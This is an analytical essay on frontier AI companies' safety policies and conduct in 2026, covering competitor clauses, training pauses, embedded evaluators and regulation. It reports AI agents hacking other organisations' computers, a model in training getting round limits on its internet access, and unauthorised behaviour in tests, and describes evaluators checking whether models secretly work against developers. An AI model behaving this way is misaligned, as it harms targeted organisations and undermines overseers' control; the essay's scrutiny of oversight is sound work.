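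Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. Independent checks were especially scarce. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive whose main job is risk. The grades are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

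The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic came first again, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. xAI's policy has fixed limits and no competitor clause, but this evidently didn't impress the reviewers, so a policy without such a clause is not necessarily strong.

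### How two policies can lower each other

Suppose companies A and B each block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. B's policy allows its safeguards to be up to ten percentage points weaker than A's, because B thinks its model would then add little to the danger A's model already poses. A's policy allows it to relax its safeguards as long as they stay at least five percentage points stronger than B's.

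| | Requests B blocks | Requests A blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 95 |
| After round one | 85 | 90 |
| After round two | 80 | 85 |
| After round three | 75 | 80 |

B moves first in each round, and A responds. After three rounds, A lets through 20 dangerous requests in 100 instead of 5, although it has followed its policy throughout and has always been the more careful company. In each round A lets through only five more requests, which its managers might not consider a meaningful increase. If the policy made them compare with the original level, they would have to justify a fourfold increase.

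The slide would stop early if both companies had OpenAI's clause. Once A had dropped to 90, B could not use the clause to go below 85, because A's safeguards would be stronger than its own. But if a third company with no policy released a high-risk model that blocked only 30 requests in 100, A and B could still each drop to a little above 30, provided they judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

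### The defence of competitor clauses

The clauses have a reasonable defence. Someone who wants forbidden help will use whichever model gives it, so strict safeguards on one model may only send that person to another. The strict company may then protect nobody while losing honest customers whose requests it refuses by mistake.

How much protection remains depends on how hard people try. If everyone makes one attempt on each model, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 29 people in 100 get help when A blocks 95% of requests and B blocks 75%. If A also blocks only 75%, 44 do. A's stricter safeguards therefore still make a large difference, but not against someone who keeps rewording a request to B until it works.

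This reasoning also covers only misuse. If a company trains an agent that breaks out of its test environment, the company has added a separate danger, and a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce it. Most of the incidents that led to pauses in 2026 were of this kind, so a competitor clause would have been a poor reason to relax the safeguards against them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers a separate defence, arguing that a successful and careful company can lead others to improve their safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those employers then take more interest in the practices. He concedes that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

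Both defences assume that the company relaxing its safeguards, or refusing to pause, is more careful than its rivals. Most developers probably believe this of themselves, and some of them must be wrong.

### What companies held back in 2026

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during security tests, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Several companies then held back models or stopped some of their work:

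| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason | Rival launches around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Work on Astra below a new security standard; some training | August; two weeks for one kind of training | Astra's hacking skill and the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Its own agent incidents | Grok 4.6 |
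| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities | From launch on 3 September | The "Critical" rating | Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from late September | A model in training got round limits on its internet access | Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 |
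| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training; no end date for releases | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Neon |

As far as is publicly known, executives made all of these decisions.

OpenAI's August pause began with its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and independent groups evaluate the model's hacking skill before release. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

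Most encouragingly, OpenAI tied the restart to conditions. Amelia Glaese, a vice president, said that staff had to bring the training runs up to the new requirements and could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). A manager under pressure from a rival's launch would find this kind of pause harder to cut short than one that ends on a chosen date, although OpenAI both set the test for ending it and judged whether the work passed.

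The new monitoring also requires extra computing power for as long as it runs, about 20% according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If a job that needed 100 units of computing now needs 120, the same chips can do about 17% less monitored work. A company that cared only about keeping up with Google would have little reason to accept that reduction.

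The Financial Times also reported that month that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The September pause covered more of the company's work, but the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives its length as only 11 days, so it had ended by early October. OpenAI's leaders later said that pausing had hurt the company competitively, and that they had not known whether other laboratories kept comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). No published figure shows how much it hurt. Still, the company tightened its safeguards while unsure about those of its rivals, which is close to the opposite of what the competitor clause allows.

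OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but dropped it after its own researchers raised concerns. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new version, depending on the planned October date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, says the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases. OpenAI still released two major versions of Astra within 11 weeks.

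### Google's restricted releases

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, Business Today reported. The restriction probably didn't last long. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. Three were presumably Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. If the fourth was Argon, general access to it began about two weeks after the announcement.

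Carbon's two-week preview for cybersecurity professionals was also brief, and neither restriction was close to a pause. Google released its models in stages but kept launching them quickly, and it is not publicly known to have halted training.

### Anthropic's delay after its listing

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January, so part of the delay had probably passed before outsiders heard about it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

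Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up for some of the lost time.

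He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This supports his view, since at that rate six weeks of work brings about as much progress on those tasks as 12 weeks did in 2025.

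The delay comes at the start of development, so it doesn't by itself give anyone longer to test a finished model. Two other measures relate more directly to release. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Freedom Bunker reports that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained frontier model may help with research on later models, except for safety research.

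Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 76 days to use each model to help build the next, while a 90-day wait would leave it no time to do so.

Anthropic's timing made restraint easier. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it already had new products on sale when it paused. It had also completed its stock-market listing on 19 November, raising about $81 billion. A company that still needed to impress investors might have waited to announce a delay, or not delayed at all.

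Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was meanwhile facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. One day's trading can't show that investors reward caution, especially since the shares had fallen a long way since their first day and Amodei's essay also proposed rules that could make business harder for smaller competitors. But the rise is some evidence against the idea that a listed company must keep releasing models to protect its share price.

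Judging by its public statements, Anthropic went further in November than its February policy required. It had promised to delay only if it had a significant lead, and it didn't claim to have one. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax, but it became stricter instead. Neither policy was a good guide to what the company would do in 2026. This restraint is good news for now, but it goes beyond what the companies promised, so they can end it without breaking a promise.

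### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei had proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Democratic governments and the industry would manage the pace of development together. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on technology exports.

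Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Musk posted "Dario is right" but has made no publicly known equivalent pledge. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had given evaluators access. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its models twice as fast, and a company campaigning for a slower pace might have preferred a different result. This suggests that METR's access was meaningful.

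OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material |
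| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Six weeks; no public findings about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so Apollo's terms are better than they may appear. Transluce also hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with information that few outsiders have ever had about how test results affect release decisions.

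Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. They have a grievance, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, gave a specific account. He said that shortly before he left, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

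OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, not Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat to the weaker of the two commitments, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. They may obtain much of the information that independent oversight requires, but not the authority.

### Governments as a check on release

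The US government has affected releases more directly, sometimes without using a law. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, links the request to fears that the wrong people would use the model's ability to hack. Security concerns within the government also delayed GPT-5.6 from June to July.

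Neither intervention slowed the industry as a whole. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 the day before the delayed GPT-5.6 came out. A government that holds back one company's model faces the same problem as a company that holds back alone, because customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. An unwritten request is also hard for outsiders to judge, because they can't see which test result prompted it or whether officials would treat another company the same way.

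The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, applies to more of the industry. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan concludes from his model that the accord will not slow the race.

The board committee will have different effects at different companies. OpenAI already has a committee with written authority to halt releases. At SpaceX, Musk can vote out any director who joins such a committee. An auditor may make more difference there, as long as Musk cannot choose a lenient one or keep the findings private.

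State law adds some force to the companies' own policies. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that breaking that policy can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for one that has just raised $81 billion. The law may also encourage companies to write vague policies, because specific commitments are easier to violate. If a policy included a competitor clause, the company's lawyers could argue that it had allowed weaker safeguards all along. The law also doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

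Amodei now wants Congress to go much further. He proposes risk assessments before training and before internal use, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that could forbid the release of a model that was too dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei gives too little thought to who would control the regulator. Le Pogam also suspects that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competition. Applying the rules only above a high level of capability would largely avoid that problem, but would not settle who controls the regulator.

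Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different plan a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want common standards, including an adjustable limit on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level. The plan would address the problem behind competitor clauses, because a careful company would no longer fall behind for taking more precautions than its rivals.

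Their plan leaves open who would enforce the standards. It also depends on measuring capability, which OpenAI favours doing with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but nobody outside the company can verify them, so a company could be well over the limit without its rivals being able to prove it.

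### How far restraint spread

Restraint spread between OpenAI and Anthropic, but much less to other developers. Both companies stopped some training, restricted their most dangerous models and let in outside evaluators. Meta delayed a Muse model, but Google rolled out its Gemini 4 models within about five weeks, and SpaceXAI released a new Grok while OpenAI was dealing with its September incident.

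Imitation explains part of this. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's evaluators is the clearest case of one company's promise leading directly to another's, and it lends some support to Amodei's view that good practice can spread through competition. But OpenAI has so far not fully carried out the pledge.

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. The August measures followed the Hugging Face attack and the first alarming results from Astra, and the September pause followed a failure in the company's own network controls. But incidents alone don't explain why OpenAI paused, because Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their agents and neither is known to have stopped training. Their incidents may have been less serious, or their executives may have been less worried.

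Staff also had influence, at least in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's management had planned to release the model but listened when the company's researchers objected. If the researchers had instead objected publicly after the launch, the model would already have been in use.

It is unclear whether independent oversight led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. Both have outside bodies with power over their boards, while founders control the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which fits what advocates of oversight would expect. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent years warning about catastrophic risk, and might have paused without oversight. Neither company has said that its overseers asked for a pause. OpenAI wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and that the Foundation's committee may oversee them. If that committee helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra,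 it would be the first known case of independent overseers holding back a frontier model. OpenAI could confirm this by publishing the committee's decision.
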